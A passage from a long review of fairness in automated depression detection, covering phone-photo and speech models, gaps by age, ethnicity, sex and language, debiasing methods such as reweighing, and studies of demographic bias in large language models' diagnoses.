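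To reduce the gaps, they gave each group its own threshold, chosen to equalise error rates. The equalised odds ratios improved for all four characteristics, even when the thresholds targeted only one, but the F1 score across the two labels fell by an average of 0.06. The models that used the language-model features or changes in heart rate over time were exceptions.

The small sample makes the size of these gaps very uncertain. If the 22 controls were divided evenly among the three racial groups, each group would have about seven. A model that raised one false alarm in one group and none in another would then have an equalised odds ratio below 0.01, close to the worst possible value. Jiang and colleagues report very small p-values, but they repeated their training and testing 100 times on the same 73 people. Repetition makes the results less dependent on how the data were split, but it doesn't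 add participants. The researchers also left out groups with fewer than five people, including the two Hispanic and two non-binary participants.

Several of the same researchers later studied 39 older adults with an average age of about 81. In *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults*, Mu, Bibars and colleagues (2026) found that facial expressions and heart signals were useful for estimating psychological well-being, but the best models had significant biases by age, sex, education and disease condition. The sex comparison is hard to interpret because only two of the 17 participants with normal cognition were men, compared with eight of the 22 with mild impairment. Only four participants were African American.

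### Photos from a phone

Phones could collect facial images during ordinary life, when patients aren't performing for an interviewer. For *MoodCapture*, Nepal, Pillai and colleagues (2024) recruited people across the United States through online advertisements and followed 177 of them for 90 days. All used Android phones and had major depression, which clinicians had confirmed in a structured interview. Three times a day, an app prompted them to rate their symptoms on a version of the PHQ-8. When they reached the question about feeling down, depressed or hopeless, the front camera took up to five photos. The study collected more than 125,000 photos in total.

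The researchers trained a random forest on the three-dimensional positions of facial landmarks. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.60, where chance is 0.50. Its predictions of the symptom score, which runs from 0 to 800, were off by 130 points on average, 6% better than a simple baseline. Dartmouth's announcement, *Phone App Uses AI to Detect Depression From Facial Cues* (2024), gives an accuracy of 75%. Plain accuracy can be much higher than balanced accuracy when one label is more common.

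Everyone in the study had major depression, so the model was distinguishing worse moments from better ones. Its results can't show how often it would wrongly flag healthy people, or whether it would do so more often in some groups. Phone photos are also harder to analyse than interviews. Nepal and colleagues cite a study of 25,726 front-camera photos, of which only about 29% showed the whole face. A newer system, *FacePsy* (2024), collects images at set moments of ordinary phone use, not only while people are answering a questionnaire, and processes them on the phone.

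### The charge of physiognomy

Physiognomy is the practice of judging character from facial features. Barrett and colleagues trace the idea that the face reveals the mind back to Aristotle and Cicero. Critics argue that face analysis revives physiognomy and makes prejudices about appearance look like measurement. Defenders usually reply that depression is a state that comes and goes, and that the software measures changing behaviour, such as how often someone smiles, rather than fixed features.

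Designers intend the software to separate facial movement from appearance, but it does not always do so. OpenFace estimates action units from single frames, and Miyayama and colleagues describe a study of older Koreans in which it detected several action units on neutral faces. Taati and colleagues generated neutral faces that had an average pain score of 2.9 out of 16, based on FaceReader's action units. A naturally downturned mouth or deep lines between the eyebrows could look like sadness in every frame of a video. The landmarks used in MoodCapture also depend on both the shape of the face and its expression.

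Researchers can test which of the two a model is using. Miyayama and colleagues filmed 45 older Japanese adults looking at a cross on a screen for a minute. The 31 people with lower scores on a cognitive test were more likely than the other 14 to have no measured raising of the upper lip. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a single frame per person, the difference was no longer significant, which suggests that it came from movement. This is weak evidence, because a single frame contains much less data and the comparison group was small. But the same check would be useful for depression. If a model did as well with one neutral photo as with a whole video, it would be hard to argue that it was measuring behaviour.

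Comparing each face with a neutral image of the same person can also reduce the influence of fixed features. The pain detector that Taati and colleagues tested does this but was still less accurate for older faces. The method is harder to apply to depression. Pain can start and stop within minutes, but depression lasts for weeks, so a neutral image taken during an episode may already include the signs the system is meant to detect. A clinic following a patient might have a recording from when they were well, but a service screening strangers would not. Even a real change in someone's face can have another cause, such as Parkinson's disease, which also makes people smile less.

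## Do detectors work equally well across ages, ethnic groups and languages?

Age, ethnicity and language all affect how people speak, whatever their mood. The evidence on them is weaker than that on sex, mainly because researchers have to divide the same small samples into more groups. The largest studies found mostly modest gaps between groups, but employees of the companies that develop the detectors wrote those studies, which left out many people for whom a detector might fail.

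### Older voices

Riad, Denais and colleagues write in *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue* that ageing affects the larynx, the lungs, the resonating spaces of the vocal tract and the supply of saliva, and that hormonal changes also alter the voice. A model trained mostly on younger adults might mistake an older person's weak or unsteady voice for a sign of depression.

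Most of the researchers on that 2024 study worked for Callyope, a French company. They asked 865 French adults to describe into a phone how they felt and how they had been sleeping, and tested their models on 131 of them. To compare groups, they used a disparity ratio:

disparity ratio = lowest F1 score in any group / F1 score for everyone

The ratio is 1 if the model works equally well for every group. Its average over ten measures of depression, anxiety, insomnia and fatigue was 0.86 for sex, 0.47 for education and 0.33 for age. For depression on the PHQ-9, the ratio for age was 0, which means that the model missed every depressed person in at least one of the four age groups.

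However, only 19 of the 131 people scored above the PHQ-9 cut-off, fewer than five per age group on average, and a group with no depressed people could also produce a ratio of 0. F1 also tends to be lower when a condition is rarer. A shortage of cases explains the result for mental fatigue less convincingly, because the ratio for age was also 0 there even though 54 of the 131 people were above the cut-off. The study gives good reason to suspect a problem with age, but it doesn't reliably show how large the problem is.

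A larger American study, *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025), found no such problem. Ellipsis Health, which develops speech analysis software, worked on it with the health insurer Highmark. They used 2,007 recorded calls in which case managers read the PHQ-9 questions aloud to health plan members. Annotators located the questionnaire in each call so that it could be excluded, since the answers would reveal the score. The model then predicted the PHQ-8 score from the words and sound of the rest of the call. The researchers tuned the model on 1,336 calls and tested it on the other 671.

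They measured its performance by concordance:

concordance = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the correlation between predicted and actual scores, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. Concordance is 1 if every prediction is exactly right, and falls if the predictions are scattered or systematically too high or too low. In the test calls, it was 0.57 for people under 40, 0.47 for those aged 40 to 64 and 0.61 for those aged 65 or over. The average error was also smallest in the oldest group, at 3.6 points compared with 4.1 overall.

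This result is compatible with the lower sensitivity of Kintsugi's model for people aged 60 or over. The model's threshold may have been too strict for older voices, and concordance would not reveal this because it does not depend on a threshold.

### Depression or dementia?

Dementia further complicates detecting depression in older people. In *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection*, Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues (2026) report that 30% to 50% of people with Alzheimer's disease have depressive symptoms. Both conditions can involve disturbed sleep, apathy and poor concentration, so a detector might mistake one for the other. The distinction matters because depression is treatable, even in someone who also has dementia.

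Gulzar and colleagues used recordings of 229 people describing a picture, 139 with Alzheimer's disease and 90 with normal cognition. Of the 139 with Alzheimer's, 51 were depressed according to the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. Models trained to identify which people with Alzheimer's were depressed did badly. The best result, a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 83%, came from a subset with equal numbers of women and men. That subset had only 29 depressed people with Alzheimer's, about nine of them in each test, but the other versions did no better overall.

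Gulzar and colleagues also tested whether a model trained to detect cognitive impairment could detect depression, and vice versa. Both did little better than chance, and the researchers conclude that the two conditions sound different despite their shared symptoms. If so, a depression detector would not automatically flag people with dementia. But the depression models could barely detect depression, so their failure to detect cognitive impairment is weak evidence that the conditions sound different.

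The impairment detector correctly cleared at least 95% of depressed people without dementia, compared with about 75% of people who had neither condition, so it did not mistake depression for dementia. However, the dataset included only ten people with depression but not dementia. The study also doesn't show what would happen if a clinic used a depression detector trained on healthy younger adults to screen people with undiagnosed dementia.

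### When a healthy person outranks a depressed one

A detector can work well within every age group and still treat one of them unfairly. If a clinic has time to call only some of its patients and starts with the highest scores, it matters whether depressed people from one group score higher than healthy people from another. In *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) call this kind of failure ranking bias and illustrate it with a hypothetical tool that treats heavy phone use as a sign of depression.

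To put invented numbers on their example, suppose healthy young people use their phones for four hours a day and depressed young people for six, while healthy older people use theirs for one hour and depressed older people for three. Within each age group, the tool ranks every depressed person above every healthy one. But it ranks depressed older people, at three hours, below healthy young people, at four. The clinic would therefore call every healthy young person before any depressed older person.

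Researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well a detector ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example, the AUC is 1 within each age group. If the two groups are the same size and have the same rate of depression, the overall AUC is only 0.75, because one in four comparisons is between a depressed older person and a healthy young one, and the detector ranks those pairs wrongly. Reporting only the AUC within each group would hide this problem.

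Adler and colleagues therefore add two comparisons. The first compares a group's depressed members with healthy people from other groups, and a low value means the tool overlooks depression in that group. The second compares a group's healthy members with depressed people from other groups, and a low value means the tool ranks those healthy members too high for depression.

The researchers tested a real model on 650 Americans, who let an app record their location and phone use for 16 weeks between 2019 and 2021 and answered the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire every three weeks. The model's overall AUC was 0.55. It gave older people higher scores, the opposite of the age bias in the example. Depressed people aged 65 to 74 scored higher than healthy people of other ages in 67% of comparisons, but depressed people aged 18 to 25 did so in only 50%. Healthy people aged 65 to 74 correctly scored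 lower than depressed people of other ages in just 46% of comparisons. Only 22 participants were aged 65 to 74.

The gaps by work and income were at least as large. The model ranked healthy unemployed people below depressed people with a different employment status in only 38% of comparisons, so it usually got the order wrong. For healthy people with family incomes under $20,000, the figure was 42%.

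Adler and colleagues traced these errors to behaviours whose link to depression differed between groups. The model treated frequent morning phone use as a sign of health. This was right for people aged 18 to 25, but among those aged 65 to 74, more morning use was linked to more depression. A regular daily pattern of movement was linked to less depression among employed people but more among people on disability. The researchers suggest that people with little money may travel for stressful reasons, such as sorting out government payments. During the pandemic, some also had to travel to work and risk infection, so the pattern may not hold in other years.

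In the phone example, a separate threshold for each age group would solve the problem. Separate thresholds would not help much with the real model, because its scores contained no useful information about who was depressed among Black participants (AUC 0.50) or people with the lowest incomes (AUC 0.46).

Some ranking bias may also be unavoidable. If depression is more common among unemployed people, a calibrated but imperfect model has to give healthy unemployed people higher scores on average than healthy employed people, which follows from a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues. Adler and colleagues found that differences in base rates were sometimes, but not always, associated with this bias.

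### What small studies of ethnicity can show

A voice can reveal something about a speaker's ethnicity, so a model could use ethnicity as a shortcut, as it can with sex. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which listeners who heard full sentences could tell African American from white speakers about 75% of the time. It is less clear which acoustic features differ. One study they cite found no difference in pitch between 20 African American and 20 white adults, while another found lower pitch in African American women than in white women but no such difference among men.

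One study of anxiety during public speaking used recordings of 30 native English speakers. For each speaker, a model trained on the other 29 estimated anxiety from pitch, loudness, jitter and shimmer.

| Group | Speakers | Average anxiety, self-reported | Average anxiety, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American women | 3 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| African American men | 3 | 44.3 | 51.3 |
| Hispanic women | 2 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
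| Hispanic men | 7 | 56.8 | 51.8 |
| White women | 9 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| White men | 6 | 51.8 | 51.9 |

The model overestimated the anxiety of African American women by more than eight points and underestimated that of Hispanic men by five. But its average estimates for all six groups were between 50 and 52. A program that ignored the recordings and gave everyone a score of 51 would have produced almost the same errors. The model appears to work well for white speakers mainly because their self-reported anxiety happened to be close to the overall average.

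Six African American speakers are far too few to draw conclusions about African Americans in general. The result for women comes from 21 recordings of three women. If one of them had reported 15 points more anxiety each time, the group's average would have risen by about five points. A model equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each woman's anxiety would overestimate it for all three one time in eight. Yang and colleagues report very small p-values, but their tests treat each recording as if it came from a different person.

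Depressed people tend to say "I" and "me" more often and to use more negative words. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, a 2024 study by Rai and colleagues, found that such markers worked less well for Black Americans (cited in Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025, *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*). A model that relied on these words could miss depressed Black people even with a perfect transcript.

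Junias and colleagues used the DAIC-WOZ transcripts to compare a neural network already trained on text about mental health with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. They gave GPT-4o-mini one to five labelled interviews as examples. By their count, only 9 African American, 3 Hispanic and 21 white participants were depressed.

The neural network recognised 71% of the depressed white participants, 46% of the depressed African Americans and none of the depressed Hispanic participants. The published figures imply a specificity of about 80% for white participants and 96% for African Americans. The network was thus less likely to flag African Americans, whether or not they were depressed, much as Kintsugi's model was less likely to flag men. With groups of 9 and 21 people, a sensitivity gap at least as large as the one between white and African American participants would arise by chance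 more than one time in five. Only three Hispanic participants were depressed, so the zero is very weak evidence of the network's sensitivity for that group.

The language model reversed the order. With one example interview, its average of sensitivity and specificity was 84% for African Americans, 69% for Hispanic participants and 66% for white participants. Since the interviews were the same, the neural network's poorer result for African Americans can't be due only to how they talk about depression. The language model also narrowed the gap in sensitivity between the sexes, recognising 81% of depressed women and 74% of depressed men, compared with 53% and 39% for the neural network. But it wrongly flagged about 36% of healthy men and 23% of healthy women.

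The models may not have relied on the participants' own words. At least one of them, the neural network, also processed the interviewer's questions, which in DAIC-WOZ can reveal who has already had a diagnosis.

### What larger studies found

The best evidence that ethnic gaps can be small comes from *A multimodal Bayesian Network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction* (Norbury, Fairs and colleagues, 2025). Most of the researchers worked for thymia, a London company whose system combines the sound, timing and content of speech. They recruited 30,135 people in Britain and the United States through an online platform. Participants read a fable aloud, described their recent mood and filled in the PHQ-8.

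Most of the recordings were used for training, so the fairness results for depression come from about 1,490 people. The AUC was 0.85 for white participants and 0.84 for everyone else. It was 0.83 for people under 35 and 0.85 for those aged 35 or over. Similar AUCs within groups do not rule out ranking bias, but the researchers also compared error rates at a single threshold. Their combined measure differed by 2 percentage points between the two ethnic groups and by 10 points between the two age groups. These results deserve more weight than those of Yang or Junias and their colleagues because they cover many more people.

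The groups are very broad, though. One group combines everyone who isn't white, about 400 people. In Kintsugi's study, combining Hispanic and Asian participants would have hidden the gap in sensitivity between them. The age boundary at 35 puts people of 36 and 80 in the same group, so this study can't show whether the system works in old age.

The predicted risks may also be less accurate for one of the ethnic groups. Calibration error differed by 5.5 percentage points between white participants and the rest, the largest difference for depression in any comparison. Part of this difference could be due to chance, because calibration is hard to measure precisely in 400 people.

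A larger concern is how the study defined depression. Norbury and colleagues counted people as depressed only if they had both a score of 10 or more and a previous mental health diagnosis, and as not depressed only if they had a lower score and no diagnosis. The main results left out everyone else, about 39% of the 2,431 people in the test set. The excluded group includes people with high scores but no diagnosis, whom a screening service would most want to find. If one ethnic group has less access to doctors, the rule also removes more of its depressed members. The system's overall AUC stayed above 0.82 under two definitions that ignored previous diagnoses, but the researchers did not repeat the comparison between ethnic groups using those definitions.

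Karlin and colleagues had no information about ethnicity, but they used each member's zip code to look up a social vulnerability index, which combines 16 factors such as poverty, unemployment and crowded housing. In the test calls, concordance fell from 0.61 in the least vulnerable areas to 0.54, 0.47 and then 0.44 in the most vulnerable. The last group had only 51 people. But concordance also fell from 0.61 to 0.46 between the least and most vulnerable areas in the calls used for tuning, which came from different people, so chance is less likely to explain the gap. Adler and colleagues also found that their model was worse at ranking people with the lowest incomes, although it used phone data instead of speech.

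Karlin and colleagues nevertheless describe the model's performance as consistent across subgroups, partly because the AUC they report is exactly 0.81 in all 11 subgroups of the test calls. An unchanging AUC is hard to reconcile with concordance that varied from 0.44 to 0.61, so the 11 figures may just be the overall result repeated. The companies behind both studies stand to gain from a finding of fairness, which is a reason to check how they chose the groups and exclusions.

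### Culture or recording method?

A detector trained in one country may fail in another if people there express depression differently. Cameron and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing 78 participants from a Chinese dataset with the 275 Americans in E-DAIC.

In the Chinese recordings, depressed and non-depressed people differed significantly in pitch, loudness and the spread of energy across frequencies, whichever interview question they were answering. In the American recordings, they did not differ significantly in any of these. The American sample was more than three times as large, so a lack of participants does not explain the result. Depressed Chinese participants also held their heads differently from non-depressed ones on six of the seven questions with usable video, and moved their faces differently on three. In the American videos, the two groups differed only in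 the direction of their gaze.

Models trained on these features were also much more accurate on the Chinese data. Using the voice alone, seven standard types of model were 86% to 94% accurate, compared with 59% to 69% on the American data. Depression affected the frequency spectrum of women's and men's voices differently in the Chinese data, but not in the American data. The voice models flagged Chinese women 0.44 to 0.75 times as often as Chinese men, whereas we would expect a model that associates a female voice with depression to flag women more often. These ratios may partly reflect how many of the women and men were depressed.

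One explanation is that depression is easier to hear and see in China. Another is that the Chinese participants answered 12 questions that clinicians had approved, while the Americans had a more casual conversation with an animated character. Asking everyone the same questions removes much of the variation unrelated to depression. Cameron and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right, and propose recording people in several countries with a single clinical protocol.

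Their study also doesn't test whether a detector trained in one country works in another, because they trained and tested each model on data from a single country. Models trained locally could be highly accurate in both China and the United States, but the American model could still fail if it were used in China.

### Accents and other languages

Language could affect a detector even where culture does not. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, for example, so a model that learned from English speakers how much pitch normally varies could misjudge a Mandarin speaker. Being bilingual can also alter the voice. Yang and colleagues cite a study that compared bilingual English-Spanish speakers with people who spoke only English, with both groups speaking English. Bilingual men had more jitter than the other men, but bilingual women had less than the other women. A correction for bilingual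 speakers that suited one sex could therefore increase errors for the other.

Researchers often limit their studies to native speakers or to one language. Yang and colleagues used only native speakers because accents would have affected their acoustic measures. Norbury and colleagues recruited only people whose first language was English, and Karlin and colleagues meant to exclude calls in other languages, although a few remained. These exclusions make a study easier to interpret, but they also prevent it from showing how well a detector works for the other patients a clinic has to treat.

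Norbury and colleagues compared British accents with American and other accents. For depression, the AUC was 0.84 for British accents and 0.85 for the rest, but the combined measure of error rates differed by 8.5 percentage points. For anxiety, it differed by almost 17 points, even though all the speakers were native. The researchers also discarded recordings when the transcription software gave its output a low confidence score. This quality check is sensible, but it may have removed people with less common accents, whose speech such software often transcribes badly. The researchers recommend testing a wider range of accents and people who speak English as a second language before any clinical use.

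There is some evidence that text-based detectors work better in English. Junias and colleagues cite a study of large language models on a multilingual collection of depression recordings, in which the models were generally more accurate in English. They suggest that this is because the models were trained on far more English text.

A model can also fail on new recordings in the same language. Gulzar and colleagues describe a test of dementia detection across two German datasets in which sensitivity and specificity averaged only 62%. So if a detector trained on English speakers did badly on Spanish recordings, the cause might be the microphones, the questions or the choice of participants rather than the language. To isolate the effect of language, researchers could record bilingual people in both languages on the same day, with the same equipment and questions.

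## Should a system be told a person's sex, age or race?

If a detector makes different errors for different groups, one possible remedy is to include a person's group in its input. A voice with an average pitch of 180 Hz is low for a woman but high for a man, so a model that looks for unusual pitch can misread it if the input doesn't include the speaker's sex.

A system that knows a person's sex can also use the base rate of depression for that sex. Suppose 10% of women and 6% of men are depressed, and depressed people of either sex are four times as likely as healthy people to sound the way a given recording does. Multiplying the odds of depression by four gives a probability of 31% for a woman and 20% for a man. A clinic that calls everyone above 25% would call the woman but not the man, even though they sounded equally depressed.

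If the model did not use sex, both would score about 26% and both would get a call. But that score would be too low for her and too high for him, so the model would not be calibrated within groups. The base rates may also be wrong. If the rate for men is low because questionnaires miss depressed men, a model that uses it will require stronger evidence from men.

### What age and sex predict on their own

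*Manifestation of depression in speech* (Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues, 2023) tested how well age and sex predict depression without a recording. It used a Canadian collection of speech from 514 people, 111 of whom scored 10 or more on a 0-to-60 depression rating scale. The best model given only age and sex had an F1 of 0.16 for depression. A model using voice representations from a network trained to recognise speakers reached 0.34, and adding standard acoustic features raised this to 0.43.

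The comparison makes sex look less informative than it was. By the researchers' counts, about 95 of 389 women and 16 of 125 men were depressed. A rule that labelled every woman depressed and every man healthy would have an F1 of 0.38, higher than that of the voice representations alone. It would also wrongly flag 294 of the 403 healthy people, too many for clinical use. Its sensitivity and specificity average 56%, compared with 57% for the voice representations and 64% for the combined system. By this measure, sex alone is only slightly better than chance and about as good as the voice representations, while the combined system is clearly better.

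None of the models estimated severity well. The typical error was 8.35 points for the model using age and sex, 6.62 for the one using voice representations and 6.28 for the combined system. The severity scores had a standard deviation of 6.05, so predicting the average score for everyone would have been at least as accurate.

### When unequal care looks like unequal illness

Medical records reflect who received care as well as who was ill. In *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models*, Park, Hu and colleagues (2021) predicted postpartum depression from the records of Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They started with 573,634 women who gave birth between 2014 and 2018, including 314,903 White and 217,899 Black women. After adjustment for other risks, White women had 2.06 times Black women's odds of recognised postpartum depression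 and 1.37 times their odds of using mental health services after the birth.

Unequal care is a more likely explanation for the pattern in the insurance records than unequal illness. The review *Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality* describes a study of 655 new mothers that found the reverse, with Black women having 2.16 times the odds of early depressive symptoms. The mothers in the study may have differed in other ways from those in the insurance records, but these results make it hard to argue that Black women were half as likely to be ill.

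A model trained on the insurance records learned the recorded pattern. The table shows the results for logistic regression.

| Model | Rate of flagging Black women / White women | Sensitivity for Black women minus White women |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | −19 points |
| Race deleted | 0.61 | −5 points |
| Reweighed | 0.79 | +2 points |

Deleting race helped, but the model still flagged Black women much less often than White women. One reason is that other inputs carry some of the same information. Yang and colleagues describe a model that also used psychiatric history, medication and previous use of health care. Suppose that 20% of White women and 10% of Black women have a past prescription for depression, and a model flags everyone who has one. It will flag Black women half as often, even though race is not an input. The other reason is that the training labels miss undiagnosed depression.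 A depressed Black woman whom no doctor diagnosed is labeled healthy, so the model learns to classify women with similar records as healthy.

Reweighing changes how much each record counts in training. The weight for a combination of group and label is:

weight = share expected if group and label were unrelated / actual share

A training set might contain 1,000 White women, 100 of them diagnosed with depression, and 1,000 Black women, 50 of them diagnosed. If race and diagnosis were unrelated, each group would have 75 diagnoses. Reweighting therefore gives each diagnosed White woman a weight of 0.75 and each diagnosed Black woman a weight of 1.5, with small adjustments for everyone else. This makes the model less likely to use race, or anything that stands in for it, to predict depression.

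But reweighing only makes the diagnosed Black women count for more. It doesn't identify the women whom doctors missed, who may differ from the diagnosed ones, for instance by having worse access to care. The near-equal sensitivity in the table also applies only to women with a recorded diagnosis.

*Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) used screening results as the label. Its 19,430 patients came from a Los Angeles hospital that screens every woman after a live birth, so the label didn't depend on whether a doctor had suspected depression. Minority patients were more likely than non-Hispanic White patients to screen positive on the PHQ-9 (odds ratio 1.47). The models, which kept race as an input, flagged minority patients at a rate 24 percentage points higher than White patients. Among patients who had screened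 positive, the share the models missed was 18 points lower for minority patients.

These models may have overcorrected. An odds ratio of 1.47 means a gap of at most about 10 percentage points, whatever the base rate, so the models almost certainly exaggerated the difference between the groups. They were more likely to miss depression in White women. Wong and colleagues judge bias by the harm they want to prevent, the underdiagnosis of minority women. Others might object that a depressed White woman is no less ill because her group usually gets better care. The models were also weak, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.64.

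Reweighing cut both gaps to about 2 points here, but Wong and colleagues warn that it may bring back bias against minority women because it gives more weight to White women who screened positive. The calculation is the same whether a gap in the labels comes from unequal care or unequal illness. The cause can't be determined from the training data alone, so someone has to decide which it is before choosing reweighing.

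### Deleting the attribute in four populations

Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, ran a wider test of deleting demographic attributes. They used four existing datasets to predict depression from facts about people's lives and health, without voices or faces.

| Dataset | People | Depressed | Source of the label | Sensitivity for women minus men |
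|---|---|---|---|---|
| LONGSCAN, American children with varying risk of maltreatment | 911 | 363 | Own report at age 18 | 41 points |
| FUUS, students in Nice | 4,184 | 528 | Short screening, then a medical assessment | Not significant |
| NHANES, US national survey | 36,259 | 3,168 | PHQ-9 score of 10 or more | 17 points |
| UK Biobank, British adults | 461,033 | 18,112 | Later hospital diagnosis or own report | 11 points |

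In the three datasets where depression was more common among women, the models detected a larger share of depressed women than of depressed men. Among the French students, depression was about equally common in both sexes, and the models' sensitivity did not differ significantly between them. We would expect this pattern if the models used sex as a shortcut. The models were also more sensitive for other groups with more depression, including foreign students in Nice and Americans with low incomes.

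The gap was largest in LONGSCAN, the dataset with the fewest variables (at most 23). Sex was the most important variable there, but it ranked much lower in NHANES, which had 86 variables, and in UK Biobank, which had up to 143. A model may rely on sex mainly when it has few other variables. The datasets also differ in size, age and type of label, so the number of variables may not be the whole explanation.

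Dang and colleagues compared five ways of reducing bias in 32 combinations of model, dataset and personal characteristic, and scored each on accuracy and fairness. Deleting the characteristic was never the best. The researchers' own method, which sets separate thresholds for groups, came first in 18 combinations, and reweighing came first in 12. Inventors may tend to choose tests that suit their own method, but that wouldn't explain why deletion also did worse than reweighing so often. Deletion also seemed more likely than the other methods to worsen fairness for the characteristics left in the data.

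### Changing only the patient's description

Large language models often receive a person's age, sex and race without anyone deciding to include them, because a doctor's note or a patient's message mentions them. Researchers can test how these details affect a model's output by changing them and keeping everything else, including the symptoms, the same.

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from each of five developers: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, two DeepSeek models, two Llama models and two Mistral models. Each case opened with the patient's sex, race or ethnicity, age group, income, English proficiency and place of residence. The models almost always diagnosed anorexia when the symptoms clearly indicated it, whoever the patient was. When the symptoms were ambiguous, they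 diagnosed major depression in 71% of Latine patients, 62% of Black patients and 25% of White patients.

Comparing patients only by race, or only by sex, would have missed large differences between groups defined by both. The models never diagnosed depression in White women in 720 answers, but diagnosed it in White men about half the time. Black men's odds of the diagnosis were about half those of White men. The higher figure for Black patients therefore comes from the women, roughly nine in ten of whom received the diagnosis. Among Latine patients, the models were especially likely to diagnose depression in men.

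It is surprising that ten models shared such an extreme split, especially as they agreed only moderately on the ambiguous cases overall. The experiment used only three versions of the ambiguous clinical text, so a quirk of wording could have had a large effect. The models also had to give a single diagnosis, which may have exaggerated small preferences. The experiment is good evidence that a description can change a diagnosis, but the size of the effect needs checking with other cases.

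In the largest experiment, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases with 32 different patient backgrounds. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the models sometimes changed their advice on urgency, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation, although the clinical details were identical.

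### Bias or sensitivity to wording?

A model might change its answer after any edit, even one that has nothing to do with race or sex. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this with DeepSeek-R1 and 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on treatment advice. After they allowed for the effect of paraphrasing, only 5 of 120 tests were still significant, about as many as chance would produce.

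This objection weakens studies that only count changed answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added demographic descriptions to 150 exam questions, and six models changed 20.3% of their answers. Without a comparison with harmless edits, we can't tell how many of these changes the descriptions caused. The objection is weaker against McCalla and colleagues, who found that all ten models were more likely to diagnose depression in Black patients than in White patients. Random sensitivity to wording should not push diagnoses in any particular direction.

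Some studies find no effect. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) reports that race and gender made no difference when models answered questions about attitudes to people with mental health conditions. But those questions measure stigma, and a model could show equal stigma towards two patients and still diagnose them differently.

Newer models don't seem to be reliably better. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the emergency experiment with 500 cases and found no improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment for several LGBTQIA+ groups in every case, while GPT-4o did so for similar groups in 41% to 73% of cases. In the eating-disorder study, the gap in depression diagnoses between Black and White patients was narrowest in a small Llama model and widest in Mistral's more advanced model.

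How people prompt a model may matter as much as how new it is. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compares GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, changing only the patient's race and sex. A basic prompt produced ten significant differences in accuracy between groups, but a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning produced none. Nobody has shown that this works for depression, where there is often no scan to reason from. The newest models named in these experiments date from 2025. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on mental health advice. They varied whether a clinician, relative or patient was asking, but not the patient's race or sex.

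### Three positions

The simplest position is that a system should never use sex, age or race, because people with the same symptoms deserve the same result. This position has most appeal for language models, which may misjudge how common a condition is in a group. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) reports that 28,800 patients simulated by four models did not match the epidemiology of any real population. A model that adjusts its diagnosis for race may therefore be applying a stereotype instead of the group's actual rate. The main objection is that a system can still respond to a characteristic it isn't told, because a voice usually reveals the speaker's sex and a record of past treatment reflects unequal access to care. Leaving out a characteristic can also remove information that would help the model interpret a voice correctly.

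A second position is that developers may use these characteristics only to test for bias. Such testing is essential, since nobody could have found the gap between women and men in Kintsugi's model without knowing each person's sex. But finding a gap does not help the depressed men whom the model misses. Most corrections use the characteristic at some stage, so a strict version of this rule would forbid them. Reweighing requires it only during training, so a patient would never have to state their race, whereas separate thresholds require it whenever the system assesses someone.

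The third position is to use a characteristic where it improves care for the group that the system serves worse. Dang and colleagues chose equal sensitivity as their goal for a similar reason, since their clinicians considered a missed case of depression worse than a false alarm that a doctor could correct. But it can be hard to tell which group is served worse. In the insurance records, Black women appeared to have less depression, probably because doctors had missed it, and a model that used race as a guide to risk would have made their care worse. Some people also prefer not to disclose a characteristic, and in UK Biobank, sensitivity was lowest for those who hadn't stated their ethnicity.

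The third position seems the most defensible, but only with better evidence than these studies provide. Using sex to interpret pitch is easier to justify than using race to estimate risk, because sex differences in pitch are well understood and don't depend on who saw a doctor. Where race stands in for something like poverty or poor access to care, it would be better to ask about that directly. Developers could train the same model with and without the characteristic and test both against clinical interviews instead of questionnaire scores. If the extra information doesn't help the worse-served group, there is little reason to collect it.

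## Can the bias be reduced, and at what cost?

Engineers can narrow a measured gap between groups at every stage, from recruiting speakers to deciding what to do with an uncertain score. This usually leads to more mistakes about another group, or more false alarms overall. For depression, the evidence on how many more comes mostly from tests on a few dozen people.

### Collecting and balancing data

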